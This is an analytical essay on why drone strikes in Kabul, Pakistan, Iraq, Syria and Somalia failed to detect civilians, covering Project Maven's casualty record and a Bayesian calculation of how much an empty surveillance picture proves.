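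McKenzie said the "cumulative force" of the day's intelligence led to the strike. But no camera recorded what was in the bags. Analysts inferred the contents from what they had read about ISIS-K, so each scene seemed to confirm the first suspicion while largely repeating it. The video was independent of the earlier reports, but the analysts' interpretation of it was not, because they had accepted an informant's mistake before nine in the morning.

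At about 11:20 a.m., as three men finished unloading bags and jugs at a second compound, US forces received a separate report that an ISIS-K leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. The coincidence looked like corroboration because the team was watching this delivery, but the description would have fitted many others in a city of more than four million people.

The strike team didn't know that the second compound was the aid group's office. The Just Security article calls this a remarkable failing after twenty years in Kabul, because the military either had no full record of such places or hadn't entered it into a system for preventing strikes on them. Krebs also found no sign in the released records that anyone had tried to check the car's number plate or identify its driver. A list of aid offices, like the 2019 note about the school in Minab, could have given the team reason to doubt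 the target without more video.

### Two minutes in the courtyard

Ahmadi reached his family's walled compound, about three kilometres from the airport, at 4:51 p.m. The missile hit there at 4:53. The team had watched the car for eight hours but the compound for only about two minutes.

Under the rules in force, the team needed "reasonable certainty" that the target was legitimate and that the strike would not harm civilians. According to the NZ Herald report, operators scanned the courtyard and saw only one man besides the driver. They took this man for an accomplice, but he was Ahmadi's cousin, a former contractor for the US military. Center for Civilians in Conflict (2021) lists a 30-year-old cousin, Naser, among the dead. So the team saw a civilian before it fired, but treated him as a second target because it suspected Ahmadi.

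The commander had reasons to fire at that moment. The car had stopped, the walls would shield people in the street, and the team had set the missile to explode inside the vehicle. If the car held a bomb, it could soon reach the airport, and hitting it in traffic might kill more people. But the commander should also have seen the danger of striking a suspected car bomb in the courtyard, where its explosion could have wrecked the surrounding homes. Families were also likely to be in a residential compound late in the afternoon, and the drones were filming children in the street outside.

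There was also less need to hurry. One witness told investigators that by this point, new intelligence indicated the attackers would wait until the next day. Khan reports that the team was worried about losing the car.

### What the cameras missed and what people missed

The footage that Savage and colleagues examined came from two drones. The one with the better angle into the courtyard produced blurry black-and-white images, apparently from a heat sensor, while the sharper colour camera showed little of the people inside. Both filmed from above, which made it hard to judge the height of most figures, one of the few things that distinguish a child from an adult in a blurred picture. According to the military's own investigation, quoted by Airwars (2023), trees and an overhang also limited the view.

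Four related families lived in the compound. Relatives said the blast fatally wounded some of the children in rooms beside the courtyard. Those children may never have been visible from the air, like the two hostages a US strike killed in Pakistan in January 2015.

At least one child was visible in the video. About two and a half minutes before the explosion, as the car backs in, a shorter figure in white appears beside a taller one in black. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, who reviewed the strike, confirmed that the video showed a child about two minutes before the launch. He told reporters this was "100% not obvious" (Stars and Stripes, 2021), and CBS News quotes him as saying that the team had not noticed the child at all. According to the Just Security article, he later told The New York Times that the video showed two children and four adults nine seconds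 before the team fired.

A shudder in one drone's video suggests that the missile was fired about 21 seconds before the explosion. Operators then saw more figures, probably children, approaching the car, but it was too late to stop the strike. The CIA was watching through its own drone. Lillis and colleagues report that the agency urgently warned of civilians in the area, possibly including children inside the car, just after the military fired.

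Within 20 minutes of the strike, several officials had learned that analysts saw possible civilian casualties in the video. Within three hours, analysts reviewing the footage frame by frame had concluded that the strike killed three children. Central Command still said that day that it had "no indications" of civilian casualties, and three days later General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, called the strike "righteous". Officials also treated the large fireball as evidence of a bomb in the car. Further analysis pointed to a propane tank behind the car, so their initial suspicion had led them to misread the explosion too.

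### Krebs on aerial images

Krebs uses Kabul as one of four cases to argue that military staff fill the gaps in aerial images with what they expect, often without noticing. She draws on psychology to explain these expectations. People adjust too little from a starting estimate (anchoring), and they overrate dangers that come easily to mind, as a bombing would three days after the attack at the airport. They also tend to trust machine output too much.

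In one of her two Gaza cases, on 16 July 2014, Israeli drone operators were expecting Hamas fighters at a harbour compound when several figures ran into it. The operators judged them to be adults, and missiles killed four boys aged ten and eleven. The Israeli state later argued that its forces could not have identified the boys as children from the aerial images, although photographs from the ground made it obvious. If so, the military was checking for civilians with images that could not distinguish a ten-year-old from a fighter.

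In January 2009, Israeli officers looking at a grainy drone image of five men near the door of a house mistook firewood for rocket-propelled grenades. They shelled the house, where about 100 members of the al-Samouni family were sheltering, and killed 21 of them. The image did not show the people inside, but the army already had the information that should have stopped the attack, because Israeli soldiers had ordered the family to gather there the day before.

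Krebs acknowledges that by studying errors she leaves out the decisions that aerial images improved, so her cases can show how interpretation fails but not how often. She considers the images essential and doesn't want militaries to give them up, and she doesn't claim that decisions would be more accurate without them.

The Kabul records support what she says about expectation better than what she says about attention. She suggests that the report of a delayed attack had little influence because everyone was focused on the video, but fear of losing the car explains the decision about as well. She also argues that watching people through a drone makes them look like threats. In Kabul, intelligence reports had led people to expect a threat before any drone filmed Ahmadi, and a soldier at a checkpoint with the same reports might have made the same mistake about a white Corolla.

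She is more convincing about misplaced confidence. McKenzie cited the eight hours of observation as a sign that the team had not rushed. The team did have many chances to find a mistake in that time, but it also had many more ordinary scenes to misread, and it became surer of a suspicion that had been wrong from the start.

### The inspector general's review

Said's investigators questioned 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had been directly involved. The unclassified summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. It finds no violation of the law of war. It says the team believed the car was an imminent threat but misjudged who was in the target area.

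Said called the team's conclusion "not unreasonable" given the information it had, though he conceded that the same intelligence could support an innocent explanation. He pointed out that he had weeks to study data that the team had to digest in hours (Lambert, 2021, *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*). Said recommended no disciplinary action. Pentagon spokesman John Kirby later described the strike as a "breakdown in process" and not the result of negligence or poor leadership, according to Good Morning America.

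The review recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, wider sharing of information during an operation, and a reassessment of how strike teams check for civilians. Said also proposed red-teaming, in which someone is assigned to challenge the team's interpretation. Central Command's earlier investigation, as Krebs notes, had called the errors "unavoidable given the circumstances". That is hard to reconcile with these proposals, since the errors were avoidable if a challenger or a better check for civilians could have changed the outcome.

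It was reasonable to follow the Corolla after it stopped at the house, but it is much harder to accept that a bag, some containers and a few lifts for colleagues reasonably confirmed that it carried a bomb. The Just Security article also criticises Said for confining his recommendations to urgent strikes in self-defence, when the errors suggest flaws in methods the military had developed over many years. It questions why the team had nobody trained to look for children, given that the military had been criticised for killing them for two decades.

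McKenzie responded to such worries by saying that future strikes in Afghanistan would allow more time to build a pattern of life. Watching the compound for a day would very probably have revealed the families, but watching the car for longer might have made matters worse, because analysts would have read another eight hours of errands in the same way. In December 2016, the US-led coalition in Syria watched a building in Raqqa for six hours before a strike that killed at least seven civilians. Records that Airwars reviewed show that coalition forces had wrongly believed the people there were carrying weapons and wearing tactical vests.

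### Whether a second viewer would have helped

An analyst who watched the same video without reading the reports about ISIS-K would probably have reported that the driver took colleagues to work, moved bags and containers, and drove people home. That description could not have cleared Ahmadi, because a real bomber might spend a day in much the same way. An analyst who didn't know about the airport bomber's black backpack also couldn't have recognised a genuine match.

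The description would still have been useful, because it would have separated what was in the video from what the team had added. Without the supposed explosives, the commander would have had little more than a very common car that stopped at a suspicious house at 8:52 a.m. and a report about supplies that could have applied to almost anyone. That was a good reason to keep following the car, but it fell well short of reasonable certainty. Outsiders couldn't test this on the day's footage when Savage and colleagues wrote, because the military had released only about 25 minutes of it.

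There is better evidence that another viewer could have found the children. Investigators who looked for a child found one, and analysts had identified three among the dead within hours. Airwars describes a similar case from Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015, in which a strike killed a child. The targeting team had seen a person dragging "an unknown heavy object", and a later review on a 62-inch high-definition television showed that the object was a smaller person.

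These reviewers could pause and replay the video, and because they were looking into reports of civilian deaths, they too had expectations, which happened to be correct. The CIA's analysts are a closer comparison because they were watching live. But they had a separate drone, perhaps with a better angle, and probably knew why the military was following the car. Their warning is therefore evidence for adding a second viewer and a second camera, but it is little evidence on whether the viewer should be kept from seeing the original intelligence.

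An analyst mainly needed to be looking for the children to find them. Even someone with no other task would have had about two minutes to notice a small, blurred figure in white, and might well have missed it. The analyst would also have needed a direct line to the commander, which the CIA's analysts apparently lacked, and the commander would have had to wait for an answer. Krebs quotes one military analyst who saw movement from the house but "did not have time to react".

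Waiting would have carried some risk if the car had held a bomb, but it was parked behind a closed gate with drones overhead. Relatives said that children ran out to greet Ahmadi and that one got into the car. If the team had waited another half a minute, its operators would probably have noticed the figures before the launch rather than while the missile was in the air.

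## Pakistan, January 2015, and the wider US record: people whom surveillance never saw

A drone over Kabul filmed at least one child whom the strike team overlooked. Six years earlier, US forces had watched a compound in Pakistan, near the Afghan border, for far longer, but the video probably showed no sign of the two hostages whom the strike killed. Al-Qaeda had abducted Warren Weinstein, an American aid contractor, in 2011, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker, had been a captive since 2012. Obama (2015), in *Remarks on the Deaths of Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto*, took full responsibility and said that al-Qaeda had been hiding the men in the compound. The White House would not give the date of the strike, but a US official told ABC News that it was 14 January.

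### Near certainty

In a 2013 speech at the National Defense University, Obama had said that officials needed "near certainty" that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest, 4/23/2015* (2015), officials applying the standard in this case had to be nearly certain that al-Qaeda leaders used the compound and that the strike would harm no civilians. They were right about al-Qaeda, but the strike did harm civilians.

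The government had a lot of evidence by ordinary standards. Earnest said it had carried out hundreds of hours of surveillance, nearly continuous in the last days before the strike.

The surveillance established what kind of place the compound was, but not who was in it. Officials were not targeting a named person. Ahmed Farouq, an American who had become an al-Qaeda leader, died in the same strike, and the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* says the government had no information that he was there either. A US official told VOA (2015), the government's international broadcaster, that they had "near clarity" on what they had targeted, which may well be true of the building but not of the people inside.

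### Why hundreds of hours made no difference

Someone who lives in a compound normally fetches water, hangs out washing or sits in the yard in the evening, so each extra day of video gives analysts another chance to notice them. A captive kept indoors does none of this. An official told ABC News that the two men were probably "hidden and well concealed", which would explain why the surveillance did not detect them. Food deliveries would not have helped much, because a drone crew can't tell whether a sack of flour is for six people or eight.

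Al-Qaeda also had good reason to keep the men out of sight. Guards who expect drones overhead can make sure that a prisoner never goes outside, whereas a family sheltering from bombs is not trying to hide from surveillance, and someone will eventually go out for bread.

The White House said it had "no reason to believe" that either hostage was present, and PBS reported that Obama's defence was that there had been no evidence of them. Both statements are probably accurate, but neither is reassuring, because if the cameras could not have detected a captive, the chance that the compound held one was about the same after hundreds of hours of surveillance as before.

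It isn't obvious what officials should have done instead. They knew that al-Qaeda was holding both men somewhere. If that alone had ruled out near certainty, it would have ruled out strikes on almost any al-Qaeda building in the region and given the group a reason to take more hostages. But officials attacked the compound because al-Qaeda leaders used it, and the White House did not describe an imminent attack that the strike had to stop. Waiting for an informant or an intercepted conversation that could reveal who was inside would probably have been less risky than waiting in Kabul.

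Earnest said that intelligence in the weeks after the strike suggested Weinstein was dead, but analysts did not at first connect his death with the strike. They reached a confident conclusion only in the days before the announcement on 23 April, three months after the strike. Asked who else had died, Earnest said that the current assessment raised no questions about additional civilian deaths, because staff had followed the near-certainty standard. That is a poor reason, since staff had followed the same standard and missed two hostages.

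The US government had people looking for Weinstein, and they eventually worked out how he had died. It rarely had anyone looking for the families it bombed in Iraq and Syria.

### The Pentagon's casualty files

Before Khan obtained the Kabul records, she used information requests and lawsuits to get the military's confidential assessments of civilian casualty claims in the war against Islamic State. The New York Times' *The Civilian Casualty Files* makes hundreds of them public, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints the articles she wrote about them in December 2021. She had received 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments, covering strikes from September 2014 to January 2018. In 216 of them, the military had found the claim "credible", meaning the strike more likely than not caused civilian casualties.

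The files include only strikes that prompted a claim, so they can't show how often strikes harm civilians. To measure that, someone has to pick an area and investigate every strike in it. Khan and a sociologist did this for 103 strikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed a civilian. GIJN's *How the NYT's Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War*, from a network of investigative journalists, reports Khan's calculation that this was 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed.

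The files are much better evidence of how the military looked for civilians. Analysts often relied on brief "collateral scans", some as short as 11 seconds, to conclude that nobody was in the area. In March 2017, US forces bombed several targets in Tabqa, Syria, and killed at least ten civilians. Before the strikes, staff had one minute of video of one supposed headquarters and less than two minutes of another, both in densely populated districts. The intelligence on each building came from a single months-old report.

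A longer video can be just as uninformative if the crew films at the wrong time. Khan told GIJN that in the first file she read, the military had filmed during the hottest hours of the day and noted that it saw no women or children. Few people would have been outside in that heat. Other files record no civilian presence while families were asleep during the day in Ramadan, or had gathered in one house because the fighting had got worse. Khan found that neighbours tended to crowd together indoors when they heard aircraft, but in some files officials assumed that people would leave their homes.

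Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, was one of the worst cases. Shortly before 3 a.m. on 19 July 2016, US special operations forces bombed three sites where they believed Islamic State fighters were assembling and no civilians were present. They reported killing 85 fighters. Survivors said about 200 villagers had walked to four houses on the edge of the hamlet that night to get away from the front line, as they had every night for a month. Khan documented more than 120 civilian deaths. In its investigation, the military accepted between seven and 24 and found no negligence.

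The villagers were as hard to see at 3 a.m. as the hostages, but they had been visible earlier. Residents said drones had flown over for weeks. A crew filming the hamlet at dusk could have watched 200 people walk to the houses, and would then have known they were inside even when nobody was moving.

### Children by day, an empty building by night

In other cases, analysts saw civilians but reasoned that they would be gone by the time of the strike. In early 2016 the military spent weeks watching a suspected chemical weapons plant in Yabisat, an industrial part of West Mosul. The video showed ten children playing near the target. Reviewers classified them as "transient", on the theory that they were passing through in daylight and that a night attack would spare them.

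An official from the US Agency for International Development objected. She had no better video than anyone else, but she knew how families behave in a war. She argued that parents would not let their children stray far, so the families probably lived at or near the site. The military dismissed her concerns and bombed the site on the evening of 5 March, killing 21 members of an extended family who were at dinner.

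A year later, analysts examined still images of children at a Mosul hospital that the military believed only Islamic State was using. They decided that striking at night would "alleviate collateral concerns". The strike killed four civilians and injured six.

A night strike protects people who visit a place during the day and sleep elsewhere, but it puts residents at greater risk because they are more likely to be in the building after dark and less likely to appear on video. In its assessment of Yabisat, the military praised the timing as going beyond what the law required. Before treating a night strike as a precaution, planners needed to know where the children slept, and neither set of images could show this.

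### How official reviews counted the causes

Khan sorted the 216 credible cases by what had gone wrong; a single strike could have several causes. She then compared the cases with what she found on the ground. She and her colleagues had visited the sites of 60 of them, and at 35 they found both the exact point of impact and survivors or witnesses.

| Cause | In the Pentagon's credible cases | At the sites visited |
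| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure to detect civilians | A fifth of cases | 37 percent of credible cases, and nearly three-quarters of deaths and injuries |
| Civilians mistaken for fighters | 4 percent of cases | 17 percent of incidents, and nearly a third of deaths and injuries |
| Someone entered the area after the weapon was fired | More than half of cases, but 10 percent of casualties | No figure given |
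| Secondary explosions, such as stored munitions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of deaths and injuries |

The Pentagon's figures probably understate how often it failed to see people, because it mostly used video to check its own video. Investigators visited the site in only one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. A reviewer can easily spot someone who walks into the picture while a missile is in the air, but not a family that was under a roof before the strike and under rubble afterwards. In June 2016, a strike on a motorcyclist near Mosul University killed five civilians and wounded four, several of whom had been under an awning, a tarpaulin or trees. The military counted two injured people, both visible in the footage from before the strike.

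The ground figures also have weaknesses. Khan did not choose the sites at random, and a single disaster like Tokhar can account for much of the death toll. Her category also combines people whom the cameras missed with people whom analysts saw but failed to understand, so there is no separate figure for those indoors.

If one strike in five killed a civilian, and a failure to detect civilians contributed to 20 to 37 percent of those strikes, then it contributed to a death in roughly 4 to 7 percent of all strikes. This estimate mixes different samples and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If it is anywhere near right, a crew could carry out a dozen strikes without making such a mistake, and would probably not find out when it did make one.

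Other official reviews add little about causes. For a 2018 study by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, tried to analyse the assessments as a group, but he said the final report left out almost all of his findings. The study relied mainly on interviews with the officers who assess casualties. In a dissenting footnote, he and a colleague warned that the military was likely to undercount cases of mistaken identity because it had few troops on the ground. In a 2021 report, public only in redacted form, the Pentagon's inspector general found the targeting process sound.

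The Pentagon does sometimes acknowledge high civilian death tolls. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that, in a review for Congress of civilian harm allegations, Pentagon officials accepted that two attacks in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians. By comparison, the military had acknowledged 1,417 civilian deaths from air strikes in the whole campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria by the time Khan published.

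Captain Bill Urban, then Central Command's spokesman, told Khan that the enemy deliberately lived among civilians and used them as shields, and that staff facing a credible threat often had no time to spare. Both points are fair for a battle in a city street, but they don't explain Yabisat, where the military had weeks of video, a formal review and an official who had identified the problem.

### Project Maven in Somalia

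Software could in principle catch some of these errors. A program can examine every frame of a video without tiring, and might detect a small figure beside a car that a busy operator misses. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system that Central Command later used in Iran, began by training computer vision models to recognise people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the first models learned from thousands of hours of video from Somalia, and the military introduced them at an airbase there in December 2017.

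*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, examines what happened to civilians after Maven arrived by comparing Airwars' records for the two years before with those for the two years after. The Intercept published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) lists the totals, and dividing them gives the last row.

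| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the greater number of strikes and 19 from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about nine of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, but a gap of that size would arise by chance roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

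Shabibi's main conclusion is that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't establish that Maven increased harm, and Shabibi doesn't say they do.

A before-and-after comparison can isolate one cause only if little else changed at the same time, and much else changed in Somalia. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had declared part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. These changes could account for the whole increase. The Intercept (2023) investigated one Somali strike under the looser rules in which a US team mistook a woman and child for an adult man.

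It is also possible that Maven prevented some deaths while the new rules caused more. A researcher could try to separate the two effects by comparing Somalia with a similar war in which the rules changed but Maven was not introduced. Iraq and Syria don't qualify, because the military introduced Maven there in the same month. Without such a comparison, the researcher would need to know which strikes in Somalia used the software, and the Pentagon rarely discloses this. According to Airwars, the first public statement that particular strikes had used it came from Central Command's chief technology officer, after attacks in Iraq and Syria in early 2024. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from those attacks.

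The casualty data have gaps too. Militants often force the local carrier to suspend mobile service in rural Somalia, so deaths there can go unreported. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars rates a claim as "fair" when it has at least two credible sources. By then, 31 of the 61 incidents it had recorded since 2007 met that test or had official confirmation. The minimums in the new analysis total 104 deaths in four years, more than the lower estimate of 91 for the entire campaign since 2007 in Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. The analysis therefore seems to include some allegations that that estimate leaves out.

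Investigators may also have looked harder in the later period. Amnesty International interviewed 150 people for a March 2019 report on strikes in Somalia, and more interviews tend to uncover more deaths. But the report did not cover at least 76 other strikes from the same period, and Amnesty's adviser Brian Castner told The Intercept (2019) that, as far as the group could tell, the US military did no investigations on the ground. The true toll could be well above the minimum in both periods.

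Even without these problems, there was little reason to expect early Maven to find people indoors. Computer vision analyses what a camera records, and no camera recorded Weinstein. The first models also missed much in plain view. Manson reports that their detection accuracy was below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain and poor conditions, and sometimes below 10 percent, though she doesn't give a figure for Somalia.

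Better detection can also produce more targets. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. While most surveillance was trained on the compound, the Maven software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Nothing in the published account suggests that anyone established who was in the vehicle. A survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and he lost an arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

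Palantir, which took over much of the work on Maven after Google withdrew in 2018, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians, but its published reply includes no casualty figures. The Pentagon could test the claim by comparing its records of which strikes used Maven with what investigators found on the ground. But DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that US Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

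## How much each kind of check can tell: a worked calculation

After hundreds of hours of surveillance in Pakistan, US officials were nearly certain that a strike would harm no civilians. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much confidence such a check deserves. It is easiest to use with odds. If there is an 80 percent chance that civilians are in a house, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The rule is:

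> odds after the check = odds before the check × (chance of this result if civilians are there ÷ chance of this result if they are not)

Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the chance that civilians are there, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. If the ratio is 1, the officer has learned nothing about whether civilians are there, however recent or precise the information is.

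Militaries don't publish the numbers needed to do this calculation for a real strike, so every input below is illustrative unless it comes from a named source. The calculation starts with an 80 percent chance that civilians are present, meant to represent an ordinary family home at night in a district that has not emptied.

### A phone at home

Suppose that at 3 a.m. a man's phone is at his house on 80 percent of the nights when his family is there, but on only 40 percent of the nights when they are staying elsewhere, because he usually goes with them. Finding the phone at the house then has a ratio of 2. It doubles the odds that relatives are inside, from 4:1 to 8:1, which raises the chance from 80 to 89 percent. In the afternoon the phone might be at the house 30 percent of the time whether or not the family is there, so finding it there would leave the chance at 80 percent.

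The reading could lower the chance only if men were home more often when their families were away. Abraham reported that the Israeli army usually bombed suspects' homes at night, while their whole families were present, so this was probably not typical, though some men do send their families to safety and stay to guard the house.

The phone gives more information about the target himself. Suppose the phone has a 50 percent chance of still being at the house, and a reading places it there 95 percent of the time if it is and 5 percent of the time if it isn't. Suppose also that the phone has a 90 percent chance of belonging to the right man.

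| Readings that place the phone at the house | Chance that the phone is there | Chance that the target is there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 45% |
| One | 95% | 85.5% |
| Two | 99.7% | 89.8% |
| Ten | Almost 100% | 90% |

The figures in the last column can't go above 90 percent, because another man carrying the phone would produce the same readings. Even the figures in the middle column probably rise too fast, because the calculation treats the error in each reading as independent, and a tower that misplaces a phone once may misplace it the same way every time.

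To be more than 90 percent sure that the target has the phone, an officer needs evidence that would look different if another man had it. If someone who knows the target's voice would recognise it in 95 percent of the target's calls, and mistakenly in 10 percent of other men's calls, one recognised call raises the chance that the target has the phone from 90 to about 99 percent.

US forces made an error of this kind in Takhar, northern Afghanistan, in September 2010. Clark (2011), in *The Takhar attack*, found that they had killed Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001, believing he was Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor. According to passages of the study quoted in emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011), analysts monitoring Amin's calls concluded that he had taken over a SIM card in Kabul that he had previously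 phoned, and had begun to call himself Zabet Amanullah. The card belonged to the real Amanullah, who was campaigning for a parliamentary candidate, so further readings of its location could only have led to him.

The unit insisted that the technical evidence was irrefutable and said that it was targeting the telephones rather than a name. But Amin later told a researcher that he and Amanullah had spoken by phone two days before the strike. A recording of that call would have been almost impossible to explain if they were the same man. It is unclear whether anyone intercepted the call. Analysts also never looked into Amanullah's biography, which would have shown that he was a well-known local figure.

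A reliable link between a SIM card and a person can also fail within hours. A former drone operator for the Joint Special Operations Command told The Intercept (2014) that some Taliban leaders collected everyone's SIM cards in a bag at meetings and handed them out at random. If ten men do this, each has a one in ten chance of leaving with his own card, so a link that was 90 percent reliable before the meeting is 9 percent reliable afterwards. A device carried by US drones could locate a phone to within about nine metres, whoever was holding it.

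### A look that sees nobody

For a drone crew that sees nobody, the calculation needs only two inputs. One is *p*, the chance before the look that civilians are there. The other is *d*, the detection probability. If civilians are there, the crew misses them with probability 1 − *d*. If nobody is there, the crew is assumed to see nobody every time. The chance that civilians are there after all is:

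> p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

In odds form, the crew multiplies the starting odds by 1 − *d*. With starting odds of 4 to 1 and a detection probability of 50 percent, the odds become 2 to 1.

| Detection probability | Remaining chance, starting from 80% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 29% | 9% | 2% |
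| 99% | 4% | 1% | 0.2% |

The conclusion to draw from an empty picture therefore depends on how likely civilians were to be there in the first place. Suppose a look has a 90 percent chance of detecting any civilians present, and it finds none. The remaining chance that civilians are there is 2 percent at a remote warehouse, where they were unlikely to begin with, but 29 percent at a family home. To be 95 percent sure that the home was empty, a commander would need a detection probability of nearly 99 percent.

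A wrong target file also makes a later check misleading. If the file says "military compound", planners may start from a 1 percent chance that a family is present when the chance is really 80 percent. If they then take a look that detects only half of all families and see no one, they will put the remaining chance at 0.5 percent, when it is really 67 percent.

### Families who never come into view

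Longer observation should raise the chance of detecting civilians. Suppose an occupied house has a 50 percent chance of showing a sign of life in any hour. A crew that watched for one hour would then miss the occupants half the time. A crew that watched for two hours would miss them a quarter of the time, and one that watched for eight hours would miss them one time in 256.

The calculation so far assumes that every family will eventually come outside or pass a window. But people may stay out of sight because they are sheltering, too ill to move or held captive, as the hostages in Pakistan in 2015 were. If nobody ever becomes visible in 30 percent of occupied houses, the chance of missing a family is 0.3 plus 0.7 times the chance of missing one that does become visible.

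| Hours of watching with nobody seen | Remaining chance if every family can be seen | Remaining chance if 30% never can |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 67% | 72% |
| 2 | 50% | 66% |
| 4 | 20% | 58% |
| 8 | 1.5% | 55% |
| No limit | 0% | 55% |

After eight hours, a commander who ignores the hidden families will put the chance that anyone is inside at about one in 65, when it is more than one in two. The 30 percent figure is invented, but the commander would still be badly wrong if it were much smaller. If only 5 percent of occupied houses held hidden families, the chance that someone is inside couldn't fall below 17 percent. It could fall below 5 percent only if the share of occupied houses with hidden families were under about 1.3 percent.

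Mathematical models of searching usually leave out people the sensor can't detect. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability of a uniformly optimal search plan* (2026) proves that, in a standard model, the true probability of finding the object approaches certainty as the search time grows without limit. This result can't hold for an object the sensor can't detect. The paper also distinguishes the true detection probability from the searcher's own estimate, and shows that a plan that is best by that estimate may not be best in fact.

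### What a failed search proves

In search theory, which grew out of the hunt for submarines in the Second World War, a failed search is evidence that the object isn't in the area searched. The evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find the object if it was there. The theory's best-known recent use was in the search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Stone, Keller and colleagues took over the calculations after searches in 2009 and 2010 had failed, and they describe the work in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014).

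They generated 75,000 possible positions for the wreck. For each position, they multiplied its probability by the chance that the earlier searches would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results to add up to one. This is the same step as multiplying a house's odds by 1 − *d*. Positions that ships had already searched became less likely but were not ruled out.

The hardest part was estimating *d*. In the first month, two ships had listened for the acoustic beacons attached to the flight recorders. The team put the sensors' detection probability within range at 90 percent, and no higher, because manufacturers' and operators' estimates had tended to be optimistic in past searches. The crash might also have destroyed the beacons, each of which had an 80 percent chance of surviving. The probability that the ships would have detected at least one beacon was 92 percent if the beacons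 failed independently, but only 72 percent if a crash that destroyed one would always destroy the other. The team settled on 77 percent for *d*.

Aircraft had also searched the surface for almost six days before finding debris. The team estimated that such a long failure was very unlikely, so they assumed a 70 percent chance that the search had been ineffective for an unknown reason. They set the chance of missing the debris at 0.7 + 0.3*q*, where *q* was the calculated chance that an effective search would miss it. The formula for hidden families has the same form.

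Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, after a week, in an area the ships had already covered while listening for the beacons. When investigators connected the recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it made no sound. Hearing nothing was therefore even weaker evidence against that area than the team had assumed, although the team had also drawn up a second map for the case in which both beacons were dead. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out that area as already searched. He adds that a Bayesian calculation accounts only for the uncertainties that people choose to include.

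Stone and colleagues concluded that they should have calculated the wreck's position and the chance of beacon failure together. Similarly, a crew watching a house can ask how likely it is that any family inside is hidden from the camera. If a family is there, the chance that it is hidden is 30 percent at the start and about 99 percent after eight hours with nobody in view. A ninth hour with the same camera would add almost no information, and the crew would do better to call in a different kind of sensor.

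### What a different source adds

After a very long watch, the odds that civilians are in the house are 1.2 to 1, or 55 percent. A second drone with the same kind of camera can't lower them, because it will miss the same families. But suppose officers can also listen through phones in the house or trace the residents' phones, and this would reveal 60 percent of the families no drone can see. If the officers find no civilians either, the odds fall to 0.48 to 1, or 32 percent.

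The gain from a second source depends on how often it detects the families the first one misses, which may have little to do with its overall record. During a long power cut, the families who stay indoors may also be the ones whose phones have flat batteries. If phone checks reveal only 10 percent of them, the chance falls from 55 to 52 percent. To get below 5 percent, the second source would have to reveal about 96 percent of the families the first one misses.

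Seeing people leave can be much stronger evidence that a house is empty than failing to see anyone there. Suppose a crew would have filmed a family loading a car and driving away at 40 percent of the houses that are now empty, and at 2 percent of those where some relatives stayed behind. The ratio is 0.05, so seeing this lowers the chance that civilians are present from 80 percent to 17 percent. A long watch afterwards in which nobody appears would lower it to about 6 percent, provided that relatives who stay behind are hidden no more often than other families. That is doubtful, since the people who stay may be too old or ill to go outside.

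### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying ratios is valid only when the pieces of evidence don't share a source. Suppose there is an even chance that militants use a house, and an informant's report raises it to 80 percent, or 4 to 1. Two intelligence desks receive the report by different routes, and each writes that militants probably use the house. An officer who treats their assessments as independent multiplies 4 by 4, gets 16 to 1, and concludes that the probability is 94 percent. It is still 80 percent, because both assessments rest on the same informant's report.

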